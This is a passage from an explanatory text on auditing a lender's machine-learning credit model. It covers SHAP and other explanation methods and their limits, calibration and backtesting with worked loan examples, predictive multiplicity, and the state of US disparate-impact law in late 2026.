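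In the interacting model, low income adds 3 points if it comes first (from 2% to 5%) and 7 points if it comes after debt (from 4% to 11%), which averages 5. High debt adds 2 points if it comes first and 6 if it comes after income, which averages 4. In the additive model, income adds 5 points and debt adds 4 in either order. The Shapley values are therefore the same in both models, although only in the interacting model do low income and high debt together add 4 points beyond their separate effects.

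The difference can decide whether the applicant gets the loan. Suppose the lender refuses anyone whose prediction is above 6%, and the applicant pays off the debt. The interacting model now predicts 5% and the lender approves the loan, but the additive model predicts 7% and the lender refuses it. An auditor cannot tell which model is in use from the SHAP report alone, but can find out by querying the model with one more application, identical except for the debt.

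*Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) summarises why SHAP, which is based on Shapley values, has a strong reputation. Among methods that explain a prediction by adding up contributions from its inputs, only Shapley values have all three of these properties: the contributions sum to the prediction, an absent input contributes zero, and an input's contribution never falls when a change to the model makes that input matter more. This doesn't show that an auditor needs to know each input's contribution, because the comparison covers only methods that add up contributions.

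Shapley values are also impractical to calculate exactly for most models, since 100 inputs have about 10³⁰ subsets. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) describes faster ways to estimate them, including sampling combinations of inputs, fitting a weighted regression (KernelSHAP) and exploiting the structure of a particular type of model. Tree SHAP, a version for tree ensembles, suits the loan model.

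It is harder to define what it means for an input to be unknown. Most models cannot run with a blank, so the software fills the gap with values from other applicants. If it treats the inputs as independent, it will create combinations that rarely occur, such as a tiny income with an enormous mortgage, and the explanation will partly reflect how the model treats them. The software can instead draw values only from similar applicants. However, *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) cites research showing that this version can assign high importance to a completely irrelevant input. A validator should therefore ask which version the developers used and which applicants supplied the replacement values.

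Other post-hoc methods avoid some of these choices but require others. LIME makes slightly altered copies of an application, runs them through the model and fits a simple formula to the results. Permutation importance measures how much the model's accuracy falls after shuffling one input's values among applicants. A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change to an application that would alter the decision. For example, the lender would have approved a mortgage if the applicant's debt had been 15% lower.

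### Plots and monotonicity checks

SHAP explains one prediction at a time, but a validator often wants to know how the model treats an input in general. A partial dependence plot shows this. To draw one for income, the validator sets every applicant's income to the same figure, averages the predicted risks, and repeats this for a range of incomes.

An average can hide the same interaction that SHAP hid. If half of all applicants have high debt, moving from high to low income raises the average risk from 3% to 8% in the interacting model and from 4% to 9% in the additive one, so both plots show a rise of 5 points. A variant, the individual conditional expectation plot, draws a separate line for each applicant. It would show rises of 3 or 7 points in the interacting model, depending on the applicant's debt, and 5 points for everyone in the additive model.

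Partial dependence plots also create unrealistic applicants, because they give every income to every person. Accumulated local effects (ALE) plots mostly avoid this. The validator sorts applicants into narrow income bands and, for each person, compares the model's predictions at the top and bottom of their band. The validator then averages these differences within each band and adds the averages up from one band to the next. Nobody's income changes much, so the combinations of inputs stay plausible. The result is still an average, so a validator who suspects an interaction has to look at pairs of inputs.

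A monotonicity check tests whether predicted risk moves in only one direction as an input rises. The validator first writes down the expected direction, for example that a higher income should never raise the predicted risk. The validator then increases the income on each of the 10,000 test loans and counts the violations. In a tree ensemble, changing one input alters the prediction only at values where some tree splits on that input. With white-box access, the validator can test every such value and find every violation for those loans.

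This check could catch the mistake caused by the lender's old guarantor policy. The model learned from that policy that a short credit history is safe, so its predicted risk would rise as the history got longer. Developers can also impose the constraint during training. But passing the check shows only the direction of an effect, not its size, and some valid relationships change direction. For example, an applicant with no credit cards has shown little about how they handle debt, while one with 15 may be overextended.

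### How explanations perform in tests

An explanation can look convincing and have little to do with the model. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested methods that produce maps of the pixels that supposedly led a neural network to its answer. They replaced a trained network's parameters with random values, layer by layer, and compared the maps before and after. They also trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95% of them, then compared their maps with those from networks trained on the correct labels. If a map depends on what a network has learned, it should change in both tests.

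Randomising the model's parameters changed maps based on plain gradients, which measure how a tiny change in each pixel affects the output, and maps from a method called GradCAM. Guided Backpropagation produced almost the same maps even when every parameter was random. Its maps resembled the output of an edge detector, which involves no training. With integrated gradients, another common method, randomisation scrambled the signs of the pixel values but left the object's outline visible, so a reviewer judging by eye could easily have accepted those maps.

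*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) later showed that the test results depend on the images used. Guided Backpropagation passed on images specially built to contain several objects. So a validator has to run the test on the model under review rather than rely on published results about the method. For the loan model, that could mean retraining on the same applications after shuffling the labels that show who defaulted. If SHAP ranks the inputs much as before, the validator can infer little from the ranking about what the model learned from real defaults.

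Using several explanation methods at once does not settle the matter, because they often disagree. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had often seen methods disagree about the same prediction. The researchers then applied six methods to eight models and four datasets, covering criminal defendants, German loan applicants, news articles and photographs. For a neural network trained on the defendants' data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes ranked the inputs in roughly opposite orders. Disagreement tended to be worse with more inputs and more complex models, though it varied a lot. On photographs, LIME and KernelSHAP agreed closely about which regions mattered (a rank correlation of 0.90), but two gradient methods compared pixel by pixel had almost no correlation (0.001).

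When Krishna and colleagues asked practitioners how they resolve such conflicts, in 86% of responses they described an arbitrary rule, such as trusting a favourite method, or said they had no answer. Some of the disagreement may be harmless, because the methods measure different things. A gradient measures the effect of a tiny change to this applicant's data, while a Shapley value measures a feature's contribution to the difference from a baseline. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more. That may make reports tidier, but a validator could no longer treat the agreement as independent support for the explanation, since the developers trained the model to produce it.

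#### Impossibility results and direct queries

Bilodeau and colleagues proved that for some questions no reading of SHAP can help. Their theorem covers methods that are complete, meaning the values add up to the gap between the prediction and the baseline, and linear, meaning that if a model simply adds up separate effects, each input's value depends only on its own effect. SHAP and integrated gradients are both. Take any two ways a model might behave near a given applicant, such as risk rising with income or risk falling with it. If the class of possible models is flexible enough, it contains a model of each sort with identical attributions. A rule for telling them apart that uses only the attribution therefore satisfies

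specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Sensitivity is the chance of detecting a behaviour that is present, and specificity is the chance of correctly reporting that it is absent. We take each for the model in the class where it is lowest. Guessing by tossing a fair coin gives one half for each, so they add up to 1.

The theorem applies only to classes of models that, like neural networks, include certain functions made of straight-line pieces. The loan model's predictions move in steps, so the proof does not formally apply to it, although the two-input example has the same weakness. A worst case may also be rare in practice. To check, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, including one on credit approval, and explained 20 test cases per network. They used the attributions to guess whether raising an input would increase the output, and whether the output was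 sensitive to the input at all. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tabular data but also failed in many cases.

One proposed alternative is to query the model directly. In one example with ten inputs, about 20,000 queries are enough to detect sensitivity more than 90% of the time without false alarms, provided the limit on how steeply the output can change is known. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs tested together, but testing a handful is quick because a boosted tree model can score 20,000 applications in seconds.

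#### Explanation tools on credit models

SHAP performed much better in a study of US consumer lending. In *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, Blattner and Spiess (2023) worked with FinRegLab, a non-profit research centre, to test tools that lenders can buy or download. US law requires lenders to give applicants the main reasons for refusing credit, and the regulations discourage listing more than four. The researchers treated 3,000 credit card applicants as rejected because their predicted probability of default was above 10%. They then used five companies' tools and four open-source versions to identify four inputs as the drivers of each rejection. The models tested ranged from logistic regression to a neural network with hundreds of inputs.

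Nobody knew the true drivers, so Blattner and Spiess devised two indirect tests. First, they looked for other applicants who closely matched the rejected person on the four named inputs. If the model rejected those people too, the four inputs probably accounted for much of the decision. Second, they improved the four inputs and compared the drop in predicted risk with the drop from improving random inputs or closely correlated ones.

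Tools that chose the inputs with the largest positive SHAP values did well on both simple and complex models. Tools that used LIME, or ranked inputs by the absolute size of their SHAP values, did well on simple models but poorly on complex ones. Absolute values probably cause trouble because they ignore the sign, so an input that lowered the applicant's risk can be listed as a reason for rejection. A lender could therefore choose the right method and still get poor explanations because of one setting. Across the whole study, which also covered discrimination and model risk, some tools did no better than choosing inputs at random.

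Good tools still identified somewhat different drivers for the complex models. Most of the disagreement disappeared when the researchers grouped related inputs, such as mortgage payments that were 30, 60 and 90 days late. But even the best explanations were little help in deciding what to change. For complex models, changing the suggested inputs often failed to reverse a rejection unless the applicant made many changes or impractically large ones. Removing the few inputs that contributed most to racial and other disparities did not make the models much fairer, and it made them considerably less accurate. Automated searches for fairer models worked better than removing inputs.

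These results are compatible with the impossibility theorem because the tasks were different. Bilodeau and colleagues tried to infer what happens when a particular input changes. Blattner and Spiess looked for four inputs, out of as many as several hundred, that were related to a high score. They could compare tools only with each other and with simple benchmarks. A validator can reasonably use SHAP to choose which inputs to investigate, then query the model to find out what each one does.

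### Reasons that change after retraining

The lender might retrain the loan model on the same data with a different random seed (the number that starts the software's random choices). If retraining can produce models that rank two inputs in opposite orders, no ranking of inputs can be faithful to each model, stable under retraining and complete (with no ties). Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) proved this in *The Attribution Impossibility* and checked it in the proof software Lean. A faithful ranking must change with the model, while a stable one will misdescribe some models unless it declares a tie.

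Boosted models are prone to this when inputs are correlated. An early split may happen to use either of two correlated inputs. That split captures much of the information they share, so later trees gain less from using the other.

Caraker and colleagues trained 25 boosted models in a simulation of 10,000 loan applications, with five correlated forms of income and three unrelated inputs. For 43.2% of the 6,602 rejected applicants, the main reason for rejection depended on the model. But in a real dataset of 32,581 loans from the US platform Lending Club, they found no pairs of inputs whose importance ranking was unstable across models. Some inputs were correlated, but one in each pair clearly mattered more, and rankings reverse only when inputs have similar importance. The simulation therefore shows how bad the problem can get when a lender uses several near-duplicate inputs, not how often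 real applicants would get different reasons.

Noise from the SHAP software explains only part of the instability. On a dataset of breast tumours, Caraker and colleagues found that 87% of input pairs changed order in SHAP's ranking in more than a tenth of comparisons between retrained neural networks. When they kept one network and redrew only the sample SHAP uses for replacement values, the figure was 11%.

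They propose training at least 25 models, averaging the SHAP values, and reporting ties where the data cannot separate two inputs. On synthetic data, this brought reversals below 1%. For the least stable pair in the tumour data, averages over 25 models still reversed 29.8% of the time. Averages over 50 never did, but that may mean little because the researchers had trained only 50 models to draw from.

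Another drawback of the average for an audit is that it describes 25 models, while the lender uses only one. It may therefore highlight a feature that had little effect on that model's decision to refuse an applicant. For a validator who wants to know whether the data favour salary over bonus as a predictor of default, however, the average is better evidence than any single model. Reporting salary and bonus together as "income" would often serve both purposes, consistent with Blattner and Spiess's finding that grouping removes most disagreement between good tools.

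### Conceptual soundness in neural networks

Some computer scientists have tried to use explanations to assess conceptual soundness directly. *Exploring Conceptual Soundness with TruLens* (Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2022) defines a neural network's conceptual soundness as the extent to which the network uses features appropriate for its task. Supervisors use the term more broadly, to cover the model's purpose and data as well. For example, the health-care algorithm that predicted costs could have used appropriate inputs and still had the wrong target.

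In slides for a 2021 demonstration of their software, Datta and colleagues compare two image classifiers. Both label one picture a dog, so checking that label alone would not distinguish them. One labels a second picture a dog and the other labels it a cat, and the researchers call only the model that labels it a cat conceptually sound.

Datta and colleagues also treat robustness to adversarial examples, inputs with tiny changes designed to fool a model, as necessary for conceptual soundness. This is reasonable for images, since a network that changes its answer because of an invisible alteration is relying on something no person would accept as a reason. But robustness isn't sufficient, because a network that diagnoses disease from a hospital's watermark on an X-ray could also be very robust to tiny changes. To find this problem, the validator needs an accurate explanation or a direct test,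 such as removing the watermark and running the image again.

### Comparison models and predictive multiplicity

A comparison model can reveal faults that explanations miss. If a separate team builds one from the raw records, a swapped column or a badly processed field in the loan model may show up as a cluster of cases where the two models' outputs differ. This works best when the teams share as little as possible, because a comparison model trained on the same faulty file will reproduce the fault.

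Disagreement does not prove an error, however, because many models can be about equally accurate overall and still decide individual cases differently. Researchers call this predictive multiplicity. For example, the validator could build a second boosted model that also misclassifies 1,000 of the 10,000 test loans, but only 700 of those errors might be the same as the first model's.

| | Comparison model right | Comparison model wrong |
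|---|---|---|
| **Loan model right** | 8,700 | 300 |
| **Loan model wrong** | 300 | 700 |

Both models have an error rate of 10%, yet they disagree on 600 borrowers, or 6% of the sample. Each is right about 300 of them, so accuracy gives no reason to prefer either. The decision for these borrowers depends on which model the lender happened to choose. Blattner and Spiess note the same effect in their own study. They used one model to select their 3,000 rejected applicants, and another model could put some of those people below the 10% cut-off.

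The validator can learn more from the makeup of the 600 disagreements than from their number. If 240 of them involve self-employed borrowers, that group makes up 40% of the disagreements but only 20% of the loans, and the data probably do not support confident decisions about it. The lender could send such cases to a loan officer instead of relying on one model. The 700 shared errors show that two models can agree and both be wrong, particularly if they learned from the same selected borrowers and the same 12-month target. Models that match on the test sample may also diverge on new data, a problem known as underspecification.

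Auditors can also use a simple comparison model to check whether the lender needs a complex one. Suppose a scoring formula that staff can work out by hand makes 1,040 errors on the same loans, 700 of which the loan model also makes. The loan model alone is wrong on 300 loans and the formula alone on 340. The difference is 40 loans, with a standard error of about √640, or 25, so the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −10 to 90. The loan model may be slightly better, but this test does not establish that.

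### Interpretable models or safeguards

An inherently interpretable model needs no separate explanation because a person can follow how it reaches its output. Short decision trees and scoring formulas are examples. A generalised additive model is more flexible:

score = *b* + *f*₁(income) + *f*₂(debt) + …

Each *f* can be any curve, and the validator can plot it and check it against what lenders know about credit. The additive model in the Shapley example has this form. For such a model, SHAP with independent replacement values returns the model's own terms, each minus its average, so the explanation leaves nothing out. Developers can also add a term for an interaction between two inputs and plot it.

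Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in 2019 that organisations should stop explaining black-box models in high-stakes decisions and use interpretable models instead. An explanation that matched a model everywhere could replace it, so a simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere. The person affected cannot know whether it is wrong about them. Rudin also denies that interpretable models are generally less accurate when the inputs are meaningful facts such as income. In FICO's experience with credit scores, complex models did only slightly better than regression, which supports her on this point.

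Interpretable designs have also advanced in image recognition, where models have to work from raw pixels. In *FaCT*, Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025) built a network that lets users trace how much each visual concept contributes to its output. The network remained competitive on ImageNet, a standard test, and users found its concepts easier to interpret than those of earlier methods.

But a readable formula does not guarantee that people will use it well. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite research suggesting that people can take in only about seven rules at once, so a tree with 200 branches is hard to interpret even if it is called interpretable. Krishna and colleagues mention an experiment in which supposedly interpretable models made people worse at noticing and correcting a model's mistakes. A lender that switches to a simple model therefore still has to test it.

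Pérez-Cruz and colleagues share much of Rudin's distrust of explanations. They warn that an explanation may misrepresent the model, change drastically after a small change in the data, or fail to hold for a wider population. A misleading explanation can also look plausible, and there is no agreed measure of whether an explanation is correct. Yet they would let financial firms use some models that fall short of explainability standards, if the shortfall is limited and the model performs "unambiguously and significantly better" than simpler ones. They suggest safeguards for these models, including frequent stability tests, monitoring, human oversight and automatic cut-outs that stop the model in extreme conditions. If a bank uses such a model to calculate its required capital, supervisors could restrict it to certain exposures or set a stricter minimum on the result.

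Their main argument is that a ban also does harm. A bank that gives up a much better model will misjudge more borrowers, and it can't make up for that by explaining its mistakes more clearly. The proposal's weakness is that most of its safeguards act on problems somebody can observe. Monitoring would eventually reveal a rise in defaults, but not a badly chosen target or the good applicants the model wrongly refuses.

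Supervisors differ most over models that a bank buys. According to Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, the central bank of the United Arab Emirates set standards in 2022 that forbid a firm to consider a third-party model fit for purpose unless it fully understands the model. Japan's regulator accepts that validators may have to work with the best information available. The UAE rule gives banks a strong argument against secretive vendors, but its effect depends greatly on what "fully" means. If a bank has to follow every calculation, the rule excludes all large tree ensembles and neural networks. If it only has to know the target, the training data and the conditions in which the model fails, a cooperative vendor could supply enough information.

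Rudin disagrees with Pérez-Cruz and colleagues about what to do when a complex model clearly outperforms a simple one, but both would first have the lender build a good simple model and compare the two. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest making developers justify choosing the complex model in scenarios with substantially different inputs, which is a harder test than one sample of past loans. In the figures above, the loan model shows no clear advantage over the scoring formula even on that sample, so by either standard the lender should use the formula until it has better evidence for the model.

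## Comparing predictions with real outcomes

Better evidence for the loan model would have to come from repayment records. An outcome test needs those records and the information the lender had when it made each decision. The tester doesn't have to understand the model, so the same method works for a short scoring formula and for several hundred decision trees. In SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve and the other agencies note that when a model's design relies heavily on expert judgement, comparing its predictions with outcomes also helps to show how good that judgement was.

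### Choosing the test loans

The 10,000 loans that the lender kept out of training are a hold-out sample from the same years as the training loans. A good result on them suggests that the model learned patterns that apply to other borrowers of that period, rather than just memorising the training cases. It is little evidence of how the model will perform in later years, because both sets of borrowers faced the same economic conditions.

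Suppose the lender finished the model but kept lending under its old rules for another year, during which loan officers granted 10,000 loans. These loans are an out-of-time sample. Once each loan has run for 12 months, the validator can back-test the model by calculating what it would have predicted from each application. The average prediction is again 4%, or 400 expected defaults, but 460 borrowers default.

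This test is harder to pass than the hold-out test because applicants and the economy may have changed. But it covers only the one later year for which the lender has data. Auditors need the tests in the next section to check conditions missing from the records.

### Ranking power and calibration

The validator can check the predictions for ranking power and calibration. Ranking power is how well the model places riskier borrowers above safer ones. It is usually measured by AUC, which here compares defaulters with borrowers who repaid. Banks often convert AUC into the Gini index, 2 × AUC − 1, which is 0 for a random order and 1 for a perfect one. Calibration is how closely predicted probabilities match observed frequencies, which the validator checks by sorting the loans into bands of predicted risk.

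| Predicted risk | Loans | Mean prediction | Predicted defaults | Actual defaults | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 5,000 | 1% | 50 | 58 | 1.2% |
| Lower middle | 3,000 | 3% | 90 | 104 | 3.5% |
| Upper middle | 1,500 | 8% | 120 | 138 | 9.2% |
| Highest | 500 | 28% | 140 | 160 | 32.0% |
| All | 10,000 | 4% | 400 | 460 | 4.6% |

The model ranks borrowers well, as those in the highest band defaulted more than 25 times as often as those in the lowest. But it is not well calibrated, since every band had about 15% more defaults than it predicted.

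These results can coexist because AUC depends only on how the model ranks borrowers by risk. Halving every prediction would leave the ranking and the AUC unchanged, but the model would then predict 200 defaults. Conversely, a model that gave every borrower a risk of 4.6% would match the total number of defaults exactly but have an AUC of only 0.5.

Whether a lender needs accurate probabilities or only an accurate ranking depends on how it makes decisions. A lender that approves the safest 8,000 of every 10,000 applicants only needs to rank them correctly, but one that refuses everyone above a fixed risk cut-off, or sets money aside for losses, needs accurate probabilities. With a cut-off of 6%, an applicant whose predicted risk is 5.5% but whose true risk is about 6.3% gets a loan that the lender's policy was meant to refuse.

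A correct total can hide errors that cancel out. If each of the four bands had produced 100 defaults, the total would have matched the predicted 400, but the lowest band would have had twice as many as predicted and the highest nearly 30% fewer. Validators therefore check calibration by band, and also within groups such as the self-employed. When the error is as even as in the table, the lender can multiply every prediction by 1.15 without changing the ranking. This assumes the excess will continue. If it came from one bad year, the corrected model will predict too many defaults in the next.

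Both measures carry sampling error. *The connection of the stability of the binary choice model* (2025) gives a formula for the Gini index that statisticians first worked out for medical research. In terms of the AUC, *A*, with *D* defaulters and *R* repayers, it is

SE² = [ *A*(1 − *A*) + (*D* − 1)(*A*/(2 − *A*) − *A*²) + (*R* − 1)(2*A*²/(1 + *A*) − *A*²) ] / (*D* · *R*)

If the loan model's AUC is 0.80, with 460 defaulters and 9,540 repayers, the standard error is about 0.013 and the 95% confidence interval is 0.775 to 0.825. In a subgroup a tenth as large, the interval widens to 0.72 to 0.88. Nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the small number of defaulters, so adding thousands of repayers barely narrows the interval. The formula also assumes that cases are independent, which is more plausible for patients than for borrowers. According to the paper, lenders count each borrower at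 most once a year to come closer to meeting that assumption.

### Deciding how large a gap is too large

Sixty extra defaults may be bad luck or a bad model. If defaults are independent and every loan has a 4% risk, the standard deviation of the total is

√(*n* · *p* · (1 − *p*)) = √(10,000 × 0.04 × 0.96) ≈ 19.6

The gap is then 3.1 standard deviations, and a correct model would show an excess that large about once in a thousand tests. Using the separate predictions for each band gives 18.7, which makes little difference. Most validators would fail the model.

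But borrowers share an economy. Manuge (2026), in *Multivariate Residual Estimation Risk*, gives the example of mortgages in parts of Alberta that depend on the oil industry. A model may know each borrower's income and credit score and still miss that link, so when the industry slumps, defaults rise together. If *ρ* is the correlation between the defaults of any two borrowers, the standard deviation becomes

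√(*n* · *p* · (1 − *p*) · [1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*])

With a correlation of only 0.001, the term in square brackets is about 11 and the standard deviation is 65, so the gap shrinks to 0.9 standard deviations. A correct model would do at least this badly in almost one year out of five, so the model passes.

A correlation of 0.001 between loans matters because 10,000 loans make 50 million pairs. It means that the underlying default rate typically moves by about 0.6 percentage points from one year to another, say from 4% to 4.6%. A validator can compare that movement with the lender's own history, although eight or ten years of records give only a rough estimate. Improving the estimate requires more years of records, not just more loans. With 100,000 loans, the standard deviation of the default rate under independence falls from 0.2 to 0.06 percentage points, while the shared movement stays at 0.6.

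With a limit of two standard deviations, the model passes with up to 439 defaults if defaults are assumed to be independent, and up to 530 with the assumed correlation. The same 460 defaults can therefore fail or pass the model. The lender has to choose the correlation and the acceptance criterion before anyone sees the result, because a manager who already knows there were 460 defaults will find good reasons to use the higher limit.

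The looser limit also lets some inaccurate models pass. With a limit of 530, a model that understates a true risk of 5% by a fifth still passes about two times in three. A validator who reports a pass should therefore state how large an error the test could have detected.

Running many tests makes a false alarm more likely. If a validator makes 20 independent checks, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, a correct model will fail at least one of them 64% of the time. For the same reason, when a developer tries many models and reports only the best, that model can look good by chance. *Implementation Risk in Portfolio Backtesting* (Yin, Miki and colleagues, 2026) cites advice that investment researchers should require three standard errors instead of two, because the field has tested hundreds of supposed predictors of returns.

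Manuge proposes measuring the shortfall as well as declaring a pass or a fail. The measure, called residual estimation risk, is the amount a firm would have to add to its estimates to cover what actually happened:

buffer = *M*(actual − estimated)

*M* is the rule for summarising the errors. If it is the plain average, the buffer for the loan model is 0.6 percentage points. Rules based on how often the model underestimates risk, or on the average size of its worst underestimates, can give quite different buffers. Manuge concludes that there is no universal threshold, and that a firm may want more caution from a stress-testing model than from one that estimates its ordinary capital needs. The pass mark is therefore a matter of judgement, but managers can at least debate a buffer expressed in percentage points.

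### Unequal approval rates

Outcome tests can also compare how a firm's decisions affect different groups. The validator needs only the decisions for this, not the repayments. The impact ratio is a group's approval rate divided by the highest approval rate of any group. If the lender approves 60% of men and 45% of women, the ratio for women is 0.45 / 0.60 = 0.75.

The best-known threshold for this ratio is the four-fifths rule, which comes from US employment guidelines of 1978 that are still in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024). Under this rule, federal agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. Auditors have also applied the ratio to other decisions and to software, including the hiring tools that New York City requires employers to audit.

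The ratio takes no account of sample size. With 40 applicants in each group, the lender approved 24 men and 18 women, and two more approvals for women would have raised the ratio to 0.83. The difference of 15 percentage points has a standard error of

√(0.60 × 0.40 / 40 + 0.45 × 0.55 / 40) ≈ 0.11

so it is only 1.4 standard errors and could easily be chance. With 400 applicants in each group the ratio is still 0.75, but the difference is 4.3 standard errors and chance is no longer a serious explanation.

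*An Analysis of the EEOCC "Four-Fifths" Rule*, an older statistical study, concluded that the rule misses many real cases of discrimination and often flags fair practices. Both errors occur with the invented figures. If the lender's true approval rate were 60% for both sexes, about one in five samples of 40 men and 40 women would still have a ratio below 0.8. If the true rates were 60% and 45%, almost four in ten samples would pass.

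The regulations allow for some of this. A larger disparity may not count if the numbers are small and the difference is not statistically significant, and a smaller one may count if it is significant "in both statistical and practical terms". Judges also consider sample size. The law firm Constangy's *Woefully thin statistics doom adverse impact claim* describes a case in which a man argued that a promotion process disadvantaged men, and lost partly because his sample was too small.

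Even with a large sample, the ratio of approval rates can look acceptable when refusal rates differ widely. If the lender approves 95% of men and 90% of women, the ratio is about 0.95, but the lender refuses women twice as often. The ratio also doesn't show whether the groups differ in risk. A validator can examine that by checking whether men and women with the same prediction default equally often, but the result of such a check depends on which outcome is used as the target. The health-care algorithm that predicted costs would have passed the check for costs, even though it understated how ill Black patients were.

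#### US law on disparate impact in late 2026

Disparate impact is the legal term for when a practice that looks neutral falls more harshly on one group. The Supreme Court held in 1971 that employers could be liable for it under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act even if they did not intend to discriminate, and Congress wrote the test into the statute in 1991. A claimant must show that a particular practice causes the disparity. The employer can answer that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. The claimant can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact.

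The statute has not changed, but the federal government now reads it much more narrowly. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (9 June 2026) that the 1978 guidelines are unconstitutional. It argues that liability for unequal results alone pushes employers to make decisions by race to avoid lawsuits. Its example is New Haven's fire department, which could either keep the results of a promotion exam on which White firefighters did better and risk a claim, or throw them out because of race.

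The department believes disparate impact law should cover only practices that suggest a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination, and that an employer needs to show only that a practice rationally serves a valid business purpose. Under that standard, an employer could defend almost any model with some predictive value. But the department's lawyers accept statistics as one piece of evidence of intent, so impact ratios would still have some legal use.

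Comparison models are directly relevant to the search for an alternative. Equally accurate hiring models can select different people, so one may have a better impact ratio than another. The Office of Legal Counsel would require the claimant to prove that such an alternative exists, and would not side with the claimant if its cost or effectiveness is reasonably debatable.

The opinion does not amend Title VII or end private claims and claims under state law (National Law Review, *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution*, 2026). The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, has sent the White House a proposal to rescind the guidelines, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. But employers must still keep records under the guidelines for now. On 24 June the government renewed its approval of that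 record-keeping until June 2029, the employers' association DirectEmployers (2026) reports.

The change in credit goes further because the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) amended the regulation itself. Its changes to Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, are effective 21 July 2026. According to the law firm Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), the new text expressly states that the Act does not provide for disparate impact liability, and the CFPB had already stopped using the concept in supervision. The bureau now looks for direct evidence of intentional discrimination.

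The rule drew about 64,500 comments, and the CFPB said most commenters opposed it (Orrick, *CFPB finalizes amendments to Regulation B, eliminating disparate-impact liability provisions*, 2026). It is unclear whether courts will accept the CFPB's reading of the Act, according to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*. On 29 October the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued to overturn the changes, the second such suit (Law360, *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*). The National Consumer Law Center, which represents the plaintiffs, argues that credit discrimination persists in new and disguised forms (Rouzer, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, 2026).

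The invented lender's ratio of 0.75, with 400 applicants in each group, is solid evidence of a disparity. Under Regulation B as it now stands, that disparity is not in itself evidence of a breach. An auditor should state which law a verdict relies on and the date of that version. The lender would be wise to keep measuring the ratio, because a court could restore the old rule and a large unexplained gap may still prompt someone to look for intent.

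### Late, missing and altered outcomes

The loan model predicts default within 12 months, so a complete test can include only loans that are at least a year old. If a validator includes younger loans and counts every loan without a default as repaid, a perfectly calibrated model will appear to overpredict defaults. Suppose half of 10,000 loans are only six months old, and 30% of first-year defaults happen in the first six months. If the model predicts 400 defaults, the validator will see only 260 (200 from the older loans and 60 from the younger).

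The safe remedy is to wait for a full year of outcomes, but the results apply to today's loans only if those loans still resemble last year's. A quicker remedy is to compare loans at the same age. If 10,000 loans are expected to produce 400 defaults in a year, with 120 of them by month six based on past timing, then 138 defaults by month six would raise the full-year projection to 460. This works only if the timing has not changed. If the collections department has started to record defaults sooner, the projection will be too high.

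Researchers use the term "selective labels" for the missing outcomes of refused applicants. Suppose 12,000 people applied for loans, and loan officers approved the 10,000 in the back-test and refused the other 2,000. The validator wants to know how many of the 12,000 would have defaulted if everyone had received a loan.

| Method | What it assumes | Estimated default rate |
|---|---|---|
| Count all refused applicants as repaying, then all as defaulting | Nothing about the refused applicants | 3.8% to 20.5% |
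| Give them the default rate of approved applicants with the same recorded facts, here 12% | Officers refused people only because of recorded facts | 5.8% |
| Lend to a random 200 new applicants whom officers would refuse, of whom 30 default | New applicants resemble the earlier ones and get ordinary terms | 6.3% (5.5% to 7.2%) |

The range in the top row is valid but so wide that it is almost useless. The second method costs nothing, but it misses reasons for refusal that nobody recorded, such as a worrying conversation with a loan officer. Such reasons could explain the gap between the assumed 12% and the 15% in the experiment, though with only 200 loans it could also be chance. Random lending gives the most trustworthy answer, but the lender must absorb 30 defaults. Some lenders could instead look up how refused applicants repaid loans from competitors, which assumes that the competitors'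 terms were similar.

The second method no longer works once the model itself decides who gets a loan, because a strict cut-off leaves no approved applicants above it to compare with. The validator then has to extrapolate. Selection also distorts comparisons between models. A model that has already removed the cases it ranks as riskiest is at a disadvantage when tested on the remaining loans, and another model may appear to rank borrowers better than it does.

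A prediction can also change the outcome. Suppose the lender offers a payment plan to 500 borrowers with a predicted risk of 20%, and 60 default instead of the expected 100. The model may have overestimated the risk, or the plan may have worked. The lender could distinguish between these explanations if it had offered the plan to a random half of the borrowers. If 50 of the 250 borrowers without the plan defaulted, and 30 of the 250 with it, the model's estimate was right and the plan reduced defaults.

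Random assignment requires that the two groups don't influence each other and that withholding the plan from half the borrowers is acceptable. Withholding a payment plan of unknown value probably is acceptable, but no hospital should withhold a proven treatment to test its risk score. Without random assignment, the validator can compare treated and untreated borrowers with similar records, but must then assume that staff used only those records to choose whom to help.

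### Errors in the testing software

The program that runs the test may be wrong. Yin and colleagues investigated this for back-testing software, which replays past trades and calculates what an investment strategy would have earned. They ran 15 strategies through five programs, including one they wrote as a reference, using share prices from 2020 to 2024. All five gave identical results when trading was free. With trading costs, the differences stayed below 0.75 percentage points for 12 strategies but reached 3.71% of total return for a strategy that traded heavily. On a portfolio of $1 billion, that is an uncertainty of about $37 million a year. The choice of program never turned a profitable strategy into a losing one.

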